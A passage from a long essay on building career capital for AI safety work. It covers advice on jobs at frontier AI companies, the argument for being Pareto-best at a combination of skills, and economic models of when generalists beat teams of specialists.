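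The approach works better for skills than for other kinds of career capital. Practising an aptitude in an unrelated field does not give anyone Matheny's contacts in the intelligence agencies. An excellent manager at a supermarket chain will still have to learn about AI safety and get to know the people in it. This may take a few months for an operations manager and years for a policy adviser.

### The advice in 2026

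The current career guide takes a milder view of consulting. In 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, Todd rejects the fully negative position, because many of the people 80,000 Hours has worked with learned a lot in corporate jobs and then moved to something more meaningful. He still thinks there are often faster routes into the most impactful careers, and adds the newer worry that AI may automate junior office work. The guide suggests six alternatives to a job with a famous employer:

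- joining a small, growing, high-performing organisation
- entering policy by an established route, such as a fellowship or a politician's office
- going to graduate school in a carefully chosen subject
- spending 3 to 12 months learning a skill that employers value and can verify
- doing anything at which one might excel, even if it seems a bit random
- starting on useful work straight away and learning from it

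The case for small, growing organisations is partly that junior staff have a better chance of promotion. In an organisation with one manager for every five juniors, where managers stay nine years and juniors stay three, about a third of a management post opens up per five juniors during their three years, so each has roughly a 1 in 15 chance of promotion. If the organisation doubles in size over that time, it adds one more post. If there is also a 25% chance that the manager moves up, there are about 1.58 openings for five juniors, or a 32% chance each. This assumes that the organisation never hires managers from outside and that it grows as expected. Todd warns that many small organisations are dysfunctional, and that small nonprofits are more at risk than small companies because they can keep going as long as they have a good story for donors. The 2019 comparison was more favourable to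 nonprofits, but it was about good ones.

The advice to do anything at which one might excel is the least specialised of the six. In 2019, 80,000 Hours mentioned a magician who was choosing between consulting and a chance at a national television show in India, and it favoured the magic. The magician, Romil Depala, never sold the show, but he released a documentary and helped create online channels with billions of views. He has since helped a few nonprofits working on AI risk gain tens of thousands of views. His story shows that unusual career capital can be transferable. But 80,000 Hours chose this example from among the people it has advised, and Todd adds that less relevant fields require greater success.

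### Jobs at frontier AI companies

A job at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, brings both general and specialised career capital. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024) describes these jobs as among the best ways to gain career capital specific to AI. Employees see how the technology is developing and meet many of the people who will decide what happens to it. Safety researchers there may also have stronger models and more computing power than elsewhere. The companies are also prestigious and growing fast, which helps employees get jobs unrelated to safety.

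Some of this capital comes with restrictions. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or disclose that the agreements existed. Governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still has a financial stake in a company they oversee. High pay, and pay schemes that reward staying, also make it hard to leave. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic in November as a $1 trillion public company. A public listing should eventually make it easier for staff to sell their shares and leave, but shares they have yet to earn still give them a reason to stay.

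The work itself might also do harm. 80,000 Hours thinks that most jobs at these companies, including those in sales and recruitment, mainly speed up the development of dangerous systems. It recommends avoiding these jobs unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leadership, but it is more positive about jobs in safety research, security and some kinds of governance.

One person 80,000 Hours consulted defended taking even a job that advances AI capabilities, because of what one would learn there. They argued that about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, so one more researcher adds only about 1/6,000 to the total, while AI safety gains much more from what that researcher brings to it later. This assumes all researchers contribute equally, but someone good enough for a frontier company probably speeds up capabilities research more than the average conference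 author does. The benefit to safety also depends on the researcher leaving the job to work on it. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't rule it out.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, argues against taking any job at a frontier company, even in safety. Its author used to believe that the companies were the best place to gain expertise, but changed their mind after a colleague pointed out how high the hiring bar is. Anyone who can get a machine-learning research job at one is probably good enough to do high-quality research elsewhere. The author adds that staff turnover is high, mentoring is limited, and contracts may prevent researchers from taking their best insights with them. The hiring argument is a good one for skills, but it applies less to contacts or to knowledge of how the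 companies make decisions, which an outsider can't easily get. The quality of the career capital hardly matters, though, if the author's main objection is right, which is that nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe and that most safety work at the companies helps them to keep building it.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, made a similar appeal in October 2026. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) is addressed to researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he argues that safety work at the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work of LawZero,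 the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and people. He was therefore also recruiting, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

Bengio's experience suggests how such a job can affect a person's character. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless. 80,000 Hours similarly worries that employees will come to take the risks less seriously because of the people around them rather than because of good arguments.

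Recent events suggest that people can stay worried without acting on it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning. Coxon described a fatalistic mood in which colleagues accepted that the AI race was happening and concentrated on doing their own part safely. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) likewise wrote that many former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building. Both accounts come from people who left, and those who stayed may see their reasons differently.

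People can build specialist career capital at a frontier AI company and use it at an organisation that watches such companies, or the other way round. Benton was about to join METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, where experience of a frontier company's safety team should be very useful. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the opposite move. After almost seven years at a foundation, studying how much was at stake with powerful AI, Carlsmith took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Even the sources that disagree about the companies recommend many of the same alternatives, including METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, RAND and government AI security institutes.

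80,000 Hours advises people who join a frontier company to keep friends outside it, stay in touch with others who are worried about the risks, and save enough to be able to quit. The engineer, who may want to advise a government later, would also be wise to find out before signing which shares they could sell and what they could say after leaving.

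## The argument for being the best at a combination

Specialists compete with everyone else in their speciality, and hardly any of them will be the best at it. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2019) argued in *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* that they don't need to be, because it is much easier to be the best at two things together. He published the post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion about AI safety takes place. LessWrong's *Pareto Efficiency* index lists it as the canonical post on the subject.

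"Best" here means Pareto-best. A person is Pareto-best at a set of skills if nobody else is at least as good at all of them and better at one or more. The Pareto frontier is everyone who meets this condition. With a single skill, that is only one person unless there is a tie, but with two skills it can be many. A superb statistician who knows a little gerontology (the study of ageing), a superb gerontologist who knows a little statistics, and someone who is fairly good at both can all be on the frontier.

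### Four premises

Wentworth's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Easy ways to gain a lot of money or status don't last, because somebody takes them. Nobody finds a $100 bill on the floor of Grand Central Station at rush hour.
2. Someone who is the best in the world at a relevant skill can escape this rule. A few trading firms, for example, make large profits by being faster than everyone else.
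3. Being the best at a combination of skills is easier than being the best at any one of them, and some problems call for the combination.
4. There are too many combinations for people to use them all up.

Wentworth's example combines proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, with macroeconomic modelling. Becoming a top expert in either is hard. But someone who knew both well enough to be Pareto-best would be the best-qualified person in the world for some problems that involve applying economic models to protein data. He concludes that this person would have a realistic chance of a windfall "with relatively little effort".

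The first premise is weaker for people who mainly want to do good, because it concerns money and status, which many people want. Useful work that brings neither can stay undone for years, as with the projects METR would like to take on but can't staff. People looking for such work have less need to be the best at anything, although they will still compete for the paid jobs.

"Relatively little effort" is also optimistic. A new PhD in monetary economics can expect a comfortable career. Starting again in proteomics would mean giving up several years of that career, with a good chance of finding nothing worth doing that combines the two fields. This helps to explain why so many combinations remain unexplored, but it also makes them less attractive to pursue.

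### Scott Adams's talent stack

Scott Adams, who created the comic strip *Dilbert*, had given similar advice twelve years earlier. In a July 2007 blog post, quoted in *Cool career advice* (2007), he described two paths to an extraordinary life. One is to become the best at one specific thing, which he thought was close to impossible. The other is to become very good (in the top 25%) at two or more things. Adams drew better and was funnier than most people, and few people could do both. *Dilbert's 7 keys to career success* (2011) quotes a later version in which he counted four modest skills: art, writing, humour and some experience of business. The podcaster James A. Brown recalls that Adams called such a collection a "talent stack".

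Adams sets a much lower bar than Wentworth does, asking only that someone be in the top quarter at each skill. If skills are independent, meaning that people good at one are no more likely to be good at another, 1 person in 16 is in the top quarter at two given skills, and 1 in 256 at four. That is still about 31 million people worldwide, and very few of them have matched Adams's success with a comic strip that ran in 65 countries. Narrowing the world to one or two people this way would take 16 or 17 independent skills, and few important problems seem to need a mediocre grasp of 16 subjects. A talent stack can therefore make someone uncommon, but usually not the best. Adams may have succeeded because he was better at his skills than he thought, was lucky, or combined them unusually well.

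### How rare are people who are good at both?

Combinations become rare much faster as the standard for each skill rises. If two skills are independent, 1 person in 10,000 is in the top 1% at both. But most skills are not independent, because people who are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others, and many jobs teach several skills together. If the two skills have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (two linked bell curves), then about 1 person in 775 is in the top 1% at both. That is 13 times as many as if the skills were independent.

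Being Pareto-best is much harder when the two skills are positively correlated. If someone in a group of 10,000 people is exactly at the top 1% cutoff for two independent skills, on average one other person is better at both, and there is a 37% chance that nobody is. If the skills have a correlation of 0.5, on average about 13 people are better at both, and the chance that nobody is falls to a few in a million.

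The correlation between two skills can also rise after people discover that they combine well. A reader of Wentworth's post described how this might happen with gerontology and statistics. Once researchers see that the combination is productive, gerontology courses add more statistics, journals publish more statistical papers, and junior researchers find it hard to get a job without statistical skills. Eventually any good gerontologist is also a competent statistician, so the combination helps early entrants stand out but becomes a standard requirement for later ones. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, because the advantage can disappear once people have used up the combinations known to be useful, even if many others remain.

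### How many people can be Pareto-best?

For two independent skills, we can work out the expected size of the frontier by lining people up from best to worst at the first skill. The person at the front is on the frontier automatically. The second person is on it only if they beat the first at the other skill, which has a probability of 1/2. The third has to beat both people ahead, which has a probability of 1/3, and so on. With n people, the expected number on the frontier is therefore

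1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

Mathematicians call this sum the nth harmonic number. *On expected number of maximal points in polytopes* notes that it is also the expected number of records in a random sequence, such as record high temperatures in an unchanging climate. The sum is about 9.8 for 10,000 people, and it grows so slowly that only about 23 of 8 billion people would be on the frontier.

Fill, Naiman and Sun (2024), in *Sharpened localization of the trailing point of the Pareto record frontier*, describe a result that roughly indicates how good frontier members of a large group are. For each skill, some fraction of the group is at least as good as a given frontier member. The product of these fractions is typically around 1/n, where n is the size of the group. With 10,000 people, someone on the frontier might be about 100th at both skills, or 10th at one and 1,000th at the other. Among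 8 billion people, someone about 90,000th at each of two independent skills might be on the frontier. That is far easier than coming first at one skill, so the third premise holds by a wide margin if the skills are unrelated.

*On the probability of a Pareto record* (Fill and Sun, 2024) shows how much the size of the frontier depends on that condition. If two skills always rise together, only one person is on the frontier. If people all have the same total ability and differ only in how they divide it, nobody can beat anyone else at everything, so everyone is on the frontier. Between those extremes, the expected fraction of people on the frontier can take any value.

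Wentworth supports the fourth premise by counting combinations. For 100 specialties, he gives 10,000 pairs, 1 million triples and about 10^30 combinations of any size. The first two figures are too high because they include both "statistics and gerontology" and "gerontology and statistics", as well as specialties paired with themselves. There are 4,950 distinct pairs and 161,700 distinct triples. The total of 10^30 is about right, but over 96% of those combinations contain between 40 and 60 specialties, far more than anyone could learn. If people can learn at most four, there are about 4.1 million combinations. The argument still holds with that many, provided that enough of them are useful.

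### Why adding skills makes the title less informative

People can also get onto a frontier by comparing themselves with others on more skills. Fill and Sun give an exact formula for the expected size of the frontier when skills are independent. For a group of 10,000 people, it gives these numbers:

| Skills compared | Expected number of people who are Pareto-best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 |
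| 3 | 49 |
| 4 | 165 |
| 5 | 426 |
| 10 | About 4,950 |
| 20 | More than 9,900 |

Knowing that someone is Pareto-best at two skills narrows a group of 10,000 down to about ten people, but with ten skills it rules out only about half the group. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) works out how many skills it takes for the frontier to include practically everyone. By its formula, 27 independent skills are enough for a group of 10,000, leaving on average fewer than one person off the frontier.

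The same thing happens when engineers compare designs on many criteria. With m independent criteria, the chance that one of two options beats the other on every criterion is 1/2^(m−1), which is one half for two criteria but only 1 in 512 for ten. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, tested this on artificial optimisation problems. Fewer than 5% of the options were Pareto-optimal with two criteria, about half were with seven, and more than 99% were with 20.

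A person who claims to be the world's best at a combination of machine learning, Portuguese, contract law, public speaking and beekeeping may well be right, but an employer learns very little from the claim. Long combinations are also harder to check. Someone who knows no machine learning will struggle to hire a good machine-learning engineer, and someone hiring for three skills may be able to judge only one of them. A person with an unusual mix therefore needs evidence of each skill, such as a published paper for one and a good reference for another.

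### Elbow room and problem density

Wentworth uses two further ideas to judge whether a place on the frontier is valuable. One is elbow room, which is how much of the space of skill mixes lies closer to one person than to their rivals on the frontier. Someone could be Pareto-best at statistics and gerontology but have one rival who is slightly better at statistics and slightly worse at gerontology, and another who is the reverse. Nobody beats this person at both skills, but they are the best choice for only a narrow range of problems.

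For example, a statistician might score 9 for statistics and 2 for gerontology, a gerontologist 2 and 9, and an all-rounder might score the same in both. Each problem needs some mix of the two skills, from all statistics to all gerontology. The best person for it is whoever has the highest average score, weighted by that mix.

| All-rounder's two scores | Mixes for which the all-rounder is best |
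|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 43% |
| 6 and 6 | 14% |
| 5 and 5 | None |

The all-rounder with two 5s is on the frontier because neither specialist beats them at both skills. But for any mix of the two skills, one of the specialists does better, so by this measure a person can be Pareto-best without being the best choice for any problem.

Problem density is the number of worthwhile problems that call for a given mix. Wentworth's example of an empty region is table tennis and sprinting, where the best person in the world at the combination may have plenty of elbow room but no problems to solve. Wentworth thought that statistics and gerontology sounded more promising, and that cryptography and monetary economics were probably especially rich in problems at the time. If there were 50 open problems in statistics and gerontology, spread evenly across the mixes, the all-rounder with two 6s would be the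 best person for about seven of them.

Having few rivals and having many problems to solve often conflict, because problems attract people. A skill combination with few rivals may be a neglected opportunity, or it may have few rivals because it isn't useful. One academic who commented on the post had trained in two very different fields and thought they were probably among the few people who were Pareto-best at the pair, but they couldn't see any real problems where the fields met. Nobody has measured problem density for AI safety or, apparently, for anything else, so a newcomer has to estimate it by asking employers and researchers what they can't get done, which is easier before learning the second skill than after.

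### People who are better but busy

Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, commented on Wentworth's post that he had often thought about his own work this way. He said that many YouTubers were better at making videos and many people knew more about AI safety, but that he was probably the best AI safety YouTuber because no one else was attempting both.

Miles said, however, that he could think of several people who were better than him at both AI safety and communication, and who could do his job better if they wanted to. They didn't want to because they were busy with other, probably more important, things. By Wentworth's definition, then, Miles was not on the frontier. He was still the best person for the job because none of the people ahead of him was going to do it.

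Being on the frontier matters less if this situation is common. Suppose 20 worthwhile projects a year need a certain pair of skills, and ten people are better at both than a newcomer. If eight of them are committed elsewhere and the other two can each manage six projects, eight projects remain for the newcomer. Miles expressed this as a ratio, with someone off the frontier still able to do well if there are enough problems relative to the elbow room. The same reasoning underlies comparative advantage, where Dave should do research even though Carlie is better at it, because her time is worth more in outreach.

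Miles's point makes the advice easier to follow, since a person only needs to be better than whoever else is available. It also makes the position less secure, because an expert can become available in a week, much faster than skills change, and a popular niche attracts newcomers. Other people have since started making videos about AI safety. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* compares several of them and weights each channel's audience by its importance. A random viewer counts as 1, and an audience of only the US president might count as a billion. A smaller channel can therefore score higher than a larger one if it reaches more important viewers, so there may be room for more than one best AI safety YouTuber.

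### Screwtape and the work that nobody does

Wentworth welcomes the huge number of skill combinations because it leaves room for everyone. But it also means that when someone has a problem to solve, the nearest person with the right skills may be far away. Screwtape (2024) develops this concern in *The Pareto Best and the Curse of Doom*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post. Screwtape at first found Wentworth's post encouraging, but came to think that many promising projects never happen because nobody has the right mix of seemingly basic skills.

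Screwtape illustrates this with a deliberately simplified model in which everyone has 100 points to divide between their skills and the rest of their life. Leading talents put perhaps 75 points into their field, and professional quality starts at around 50. Someone who wants to sing and to record music might put 40 points into each, leaving 20 for everything else, and will be noticeably worse than a professional at both. Reaching 50 in two fields would leave no points for the rest of life, so the realistic combination is one professional skill and one amateur skill.

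Screwtape stresses that the model doesn't describe people accurately, because some are far more capable than others. It can seem right because of how institutions select their members. A university that admits students on their combined maths and verbal scores turns away those who are weak at both. Among the admitted students, the good mathematicians tend to be worse at verbal tests, even if the two abilities go together in the general population. Employers who hire on overall ability will see the same pattern among their staff. If the model were right, everyone who spent all their points would be Pareto-best across the full list of skills, by Fill and Sun's argument about fixed totals, and being Pareto-best would have no value.

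The examples are more persuasive than the model. Andy Weir could write *The Martian* because he knew about both fiction and space travel, but Screwtape has never come across an equivalent novel about car repair. Clear written instructions for household repairs are scarce, perhaps because few people are good at both repairs and writing. Many effective altruist projects share a legal entity with others, partly because the people running them don't know how to set up their own. In each case the missing skill is fairly ordinary but uncommon among people who have the other one.

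Missing projects are hard to count, and some of these gaps may have other explanations, such as a lack of readers for novels about car repair. But any real gaps support Wentworth's advice to individuals, because they mean that few people have some combinations of skills with a high problem density. They also suggest looking for a common skill that is rare in one's own field rather than the most exotic pairing. A researcher who can keep accounts and meet deadlines may fill a more important gap than one who has also mastered proteomics.

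Screwtape offers four remedies, each with a drawback:

- Two people can pool their skills, although neither may notice a problem that is easy to solve only with both.
- People can try the problem with an amateur's grasp of the second skill. A brilliant architect who has put only 10 points into teaching may still be one of the best people to teach architecture, but some methods are out of an amateur's reach.
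- They can search very hard for someone who already has the combination. With 8 billion people in the world that person may exist, or there may be only two of them, both busy.
- They can learn the missing skill themselves, which takes time and effort.

The second remedy is the most useful to somebody choosing what to learn. The first 50 hours of a new skill often add more than another 50 hours of an old one. Screwtape suggests in the comments that an excellent biologist would gain more from a week or two of learning to write grant applications than from the same time spent on more biology. This takes much less time than starting again in a second profession, and it may be enough if the people who are better at both skills are busy.

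### Fat tails

A distribution has fat tails if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. In *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, another pseudonymous LessWrong post, niplav (2024) considers what this means for choices that involve two goals. The post is about the popularity and effectiveness of different ways to help wild animals, and does not discuss careers. niplav simulated a set of options. When both qualities followed a bell curve, the frontier bulged outwards, and some options were good on both. When both followed a lognormal distribution, which has a fat upper tail, the frontier curved inwards. The options in the middle were then so far below the extremes that niplav recommends picking one quality and maximising it. When one quality followed a bell curve and the other a lognormal distribution, the frontier was almost straight.

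If skills are also fat-tailed, all-rounders are worth less relative to specialists. As Fill and Sun point out, stretching the scale of a skill leaves everyone in the same order, so the same people remain on the Pareto frontier.

The all-rounder with two 6s illustrates this. If each extra point doubles how much a person can do, a score of 2 is worth 4, a 6 is worth 64 and a 9 is worth 512. For a problem that needs equal amounts of both skills, the all-rounder then averages 64 and the statistician averages (512 + 4)/2 = 258. The all-rounder, who was the best choice for 14% of mixes, is no longer the best choice for any.

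But this calculation adds the two skills, so brilliance at one can make up for ignorance of the other. For some problems the skills multiply, because a weakness in one spoils the work done with the other. The all-rounder then scores 64 × 64 = 4,096 and the statistician 512 × 4 = 2,048, so the all-rounder comes out ahead even with fat tails. In reply to niplav, one reader made the related point that a compromise can look better or worse depending on how a person values different amounts of the two qualities.

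Much AI research may be closer to the first case. In *AI research is a max-performance domain*, AI researcher Jason Wei argues that exceptional ability at one part of the job outweighs incompetence at the rest. Wei has seen outstanding researchers with terrible presentation skills, and knows a top one who would probably fail a basic coding interview. Wei thinks a researcher's success depends on their five best works and hardly at all on their failed projects. Wei contrasts this with football, where one mistake by a defender can lose the match, and with piano concertos, where the soloist has to play every part well. Wei's evidence is one insider's impressions of people who succeeded, which leave out any equally gifted researchers whose weaknesses held them back.

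A job-seeker can find out whether a job requires a combination of skills by asking what happens when somebody is bad at one of them. If a colleague can tidy up a researcher's clumsy slides in an afternoon, the researcher should probably keep improving at research. But if a minister ignores an adviser's excellent technical analysis because the memo is unreadable, the adviser needs both skills, and a modest improvement in writing could be worth more than any further technical training.

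## When one person with two skills beats two specialists

A minister who finds a technical adviser's memos unreadable could tell the adviser to learn to write, or could hire a good writer to work with the adviser. The argument for rare combinations only works if the second option is sometimes worse. Someone whose problem calls for both proteomics and macroeconomics could hire a specialist in each, who would be easier to find than one person good at both and probably better at their own subject. Economists have studied when hiring separate specialists fails, mostly while trying to explain why some people start businesses and why firms don't divide work more finely.

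### Lazear's jack-of-all-trades

The Stanford economist Edward Lazear, in *Entrepreneurship* (2003), asked who would choose to start a business rather than work for somebody else. In his model each person has two skills, x₁ and x₂. An employee can specialise, so their pay depends only on the stronger skill. A founder has to deal with every side of the business, so the weaker skill limits what they earn:

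specialist's income = max(x₁, x₂)

entrepreneur's income = λ × min(x₁, x₂)

Here λ (lambda) is the market value of entrepreneurial talent. It has to be above 1 for anyone to start a business, because nobody's weaker skill exceeds their stronger one.

Lazear imagines two people who both scored 1200 on the SAT, the American university admissions test. One got 600 in each half, and the other got 800 in maths and 400 in the verbal half. If we treat these scores as the two skills, the first person would earn 600 as a specialist and 600λ as a founder, so they should start a business if λ is above 1. The second would earn 800 as a specialist and 400λ as a founder, so they should start one only if λ is above 2. The balanced person can still earn less than the other. If λ is 1.2, they earn 720 as a founder, which is more than their 600 as a specialist but less than the other person's 800.

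λ depends on supply and demand. When few people have balanced skills, businesses that need a founder push up the reward for being one. In an earlier draft, Lazear (2002) simulated 10,000 people with two unrelated skills and set λ at 3. About 14% became entrepreneurs, and on average they earned more than the specialists. Requiring a third unrelated skill reduces the supply of entrepreneurs further. The supply is larger where the required skills tend to go together. People who understand complex insurance policies can often keep accounts too, so Lazear expected many insurance agents to run their own agencies and few artists to run their own studios.

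The model also implies that a specialist should put all their effort into one skill, while a future founder should work on their weaker skill first and return to the stronger one only when the weaker has caught up. Taking the exact minimum of the two skills is an extreme assumption that Lazear made for convenience, but the same reasoning holds more loosely wherever a founder's skills depend on each other and an employee's don't.

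Founders can still hire specialists, but Lazear thought they had to know enough about each field to judge the applicants. For instance, the founder of a nonprofit that tests AI models for governments could hire people who are better at engineering and at policy than the founder is, as long as the founder can tell which applicants are good. The two specialists would still need someone with both skills to bring them together.

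### The cost of coordination

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market was the main limit on how far workers could specialise. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994; first published 1992), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy pointed out that a large city has many paediatricians who do much the same work. If market size were the main limit, each could specialise in a different childhood disease. They don't, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors to find out. Paediatricians do specialise in diseases that take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat, such as cancer.

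In Becker and Murphy's model, a product requires many tasks, and output equals the output of the weakest task. A team of n people divides the tasks between them. The larger the team, the narrower each person's range and the better they get at it. But coordination also costs more, because people shirk, hold out for a larger share or misunderstand one another. Net output per person is

y = B(H, n) − C(n),

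where B is the benefit of specialising, C is the cost of coordinating and H is general knowledge. The best team size is the one at which a further member would add as much to the cost as to the benefit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 10√n and C is 2n. Someone working alone produces 8 units, each member of a team of six produces about 12.5, and each member of a team of 16 produces 8. If coordination takes up more of each person's output, so that C is 5n, people produce the most working alone. If new knowledge then doubles the benefit of specialising to 20√n, the best team has four members.

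There are two reasons to be careful about combining skills. First, learning the second skill may take more effort than coordinating with someone who has it. Becker and Murphy observed that more people were getting advanced degrees in both law and economics, which saved them from having to coordinate with a colleague. Fewer combined economics with medicine, because a medical degree takes a much larger investment. Second, people specialize more as knowledge grows. No more than about 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians when Becker and Murphy were writing. They concluded that a jack-of-all-trades is less useful in an advanced economy. AI safety is young enough that a person can still learn a good deal about two of its branches, but this will get harder if the field keeps growing, unless AI models can do one of the specialists'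 work.

### A pair against an all-rounder

The earlier example of the statistician (A), the all-rounder (B) and the gerontologist (C) shows how much depends on the way a project uses people's time. Their skills, with statistics first, are A (9, 2), B (6, 6) and C (2, 9). Suppose a project's output equals the weaker of the two skills present. Alone, A and C each produce 2 and B produces 6. Together, A and C have a 9 in both skills, so they produce 9 − c, where c is the output they lose to coordination.

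If A and C are both needed full time, the employer pays two people for one project. Output per head is (9 − c)/2, which is at most 4.5, so B produces more per head even if coordination takes nothing away from output. But if each specialist is needed only half the time, the pair can run two projects at once. Output per head is then 9 − c, which is higher than B's as long as c is below 3. The table adds two cases in between.

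| Share of the project for which each specialist must be present | Pair's output per head | The pair beats B if |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | (9 − c)/2 | Never |
| Three quarters | (9 − c)/1.5 | Never, though it ties if c is 0 |
| 60% | (9 − c)/1.2 | c is below 1.8 |
| Half | 9 − c | c is below 3 |

The last three rows assume that the employer has other projects to fill the rest of the specialists' time. A large organisation probably does, but a nonprofit with one project would have to find specialists willing to work part time.

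B also has to be reasonably good at both skills. With two 4s instead of two 6s, B would lose even to a full-time pair if c were below 1. And if the project needs a level of 7 to work at all, B can't do it, however cheap B is, but the pair can as long as c is no more than 2.

Output per head is the wrong measure if quality is worth much more than quantity. If each extra level doubles a project's value, one project at level 9 is worth eight at level 6. The pair then beats B when c is below 2, even if both specialists have to work full time. An employer who wants one excellent result should therefore be much more willing to pay two salaries than one who wants many adequate results.

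### Conditions for breadth and for depth

A person with both skills has the largest advantage over two specialists when the two halves of a job keep affecting each other. Someone designing a test of whether an AI model complies with a law has to know what the law means to decide what to measure, and what engineers can measure may change how officials ought to word the law. Two specialists would have to stop and explain themselves at every step. Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't easily put it into words. An experienced engineer may suspect that a result is wrong long before they can say why, and a policy colleague who wasn't there when the result came in won't share the suspicion.

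Even simple joint work slows people down. In *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020), Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri had people identify animals in wildlife photographs and found that pairs were slower than individuals. Having a trained partner improved untrained people's accuracy only on the hardest task.

Small teams also benefit from people with several skills. *The Equilibrium Organization of Labor* gives the example of a building superintendent who does all the small repairs tolerably well. A professional could do each repair more easily, but calling one in every time is expensive. For a larger job, such as rewiring, the owner hires an electrician. Very large landlords, such as universities, have enough work to employ specialists for both small and large jobs. Similarly, an AI safety organisation with six staff may have only a few hours a week of legal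 questions, press enquiries and budgeting, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer, a press officer and an accountant.

Sometimes a second specialist can't be included. An official may invite only one outside expert to a meeting, and that person has to answer both the technical and the political questions without consulting a colleague. Secrecy is another reason to involve fewer people, since anyone who learns about a security flaw might leak it.

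Depth in one skill is worth more than a second skill when the tasks need little coordination. A researcher and an accountant at the same organisation can both do excellent work while speaking once a month, so neither gains much from learning the other's job. Depth is also worth more when success depends on the single best idea, as Jason Wei thinks it does in AI research.

The difficulty of the problems matters too. *Specialists and Generalists* (Anderson, 2011) models workers who can learn either more skills in one field or fewer skills across two, because starting a second field takes extra effort. Each skill gives a worker one attempt at a problem. If anybody can work on any problem, specialists always do better because they get more attempts. But jargon, funding rules or ignorance may keep them away from problems in the other field. Suppose a specialist has three skills, a generalist has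 two, and 80% of problems are in the specialist's field. If each skill has a 50% chance of solving a problem, the specialist solves 70% of all problems and the generalist 75%. If each skill has a 10% chance, the specialist solves about 22% and the generalist 19%. So specialising is the better choice when problems are hard, even if it puts some of them out of reach.

This may be bad for the group. When ten people work on the harder problems, the chance that at least one finds a solution is about 77% if they all specialise in the larger field, but 88% if they are all generalists. Anderson concludes that some fields will have too few generalists, and that paying people to train broadly could help. This shortage is another possible explanation for the missing projects that Screwtape noticed. The basic model treats skills as separate attempts, so it is a better description of people who move between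 problems than of people who need both skills at once. Anderson also finds that when problems have several parts, generalists can do better even without barriers, if using the best tool for each part makes a large difference.

Generalists can also work in teams. *The Death of Renaissance Scientist (2023)* reports that specialist teams became less likely to produce highly disruptive papers as they brought in more fields, while generalist teams did not.

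### Typecasting

B also has to get hired, and employers can't see B's scores. A CV with three years of engineering and three of policy could belong to someone good at both, or to someone who failed at engineering and then tried policy.

*Robust Identities or Non-Entities?* (Zuckerman, Kim and colleagues, 2002) describes hiring as a two-stage choice. Employers first discard everyone who doesn't fit the category they have in mind, then compare the rest. A candidate with a mixed background may be discarded before anyone compares their skills. For example, a department looking for a quantitative sociologist may rule out someone known for qualitative work, on the reasonable assumption that few people excel at both. This rule works for most applicants, but it excludes the rare person who is good at both.

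Zuckerman and colleagues tested this using the Internet Movie Database. They checked whether each actor who appeared in a film between 1992 and 1994 appeared in another between 1995 and 1997. For newcomers, concentrating heavily on one genre raised the estimated chance of appearing in another film to 21.3%, compared with 16.4% for an average degree of concentration. For actors who had worked before 1992, it lowered the chance from 38.4% to 33.5%. These estimates control for the number of films an actor had made, how prominent their roles were and how much the films earned. The data don't include offers that actors turned down. Specialists may also have been better at their genre, although this wouldn't easily explain why the advantage disappeared with experience.

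If the same pattern holds elsewhere, newcomers should establish themselves in one recognisable role before advertising a combination. But acting is an extreme case, since only about 30% of actors who appear in a film during a given three-year period ever get another role. Zuckerman and colleagues expect typecasting to be stronger where agents or recruiters screen candidates, and weaker where employers can easily judge skill or rely on credentials. It should also be weaker where applicants can show each employer a different CV.

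Showing employers finished work may help people with mixed backgrounds. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Elance, an online marketplace where employers could see each freelancer's past jobs and ratings. In *An idiosyncrasy credit or a generalist discount?*, Leung and Ng (2014) argue that a varied history is ambiguous, so employers interpret it using whatever else they know. They found that variety helped freelancers who had good ratings or past jobs relevant to the new one. This may not apply as well to longer-term jobs, because hiring someone for several years is much riskier than hiring a freelancer for one task.

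The order of the jobs also matters. The reporter Shankar Vedantam, discussing other research by Leung on New Hampshire Public Radio (2014), explained that someone who has worked in many areas through connected steps is more likely to look like a renaissance person. Employers tend to see someone who has jumped around as a dilettante. An engineer who moves into testing AI models and then into writing testing standards may therefore get hired more easily than one who goes straight into politics, even if both end up with the same skills.

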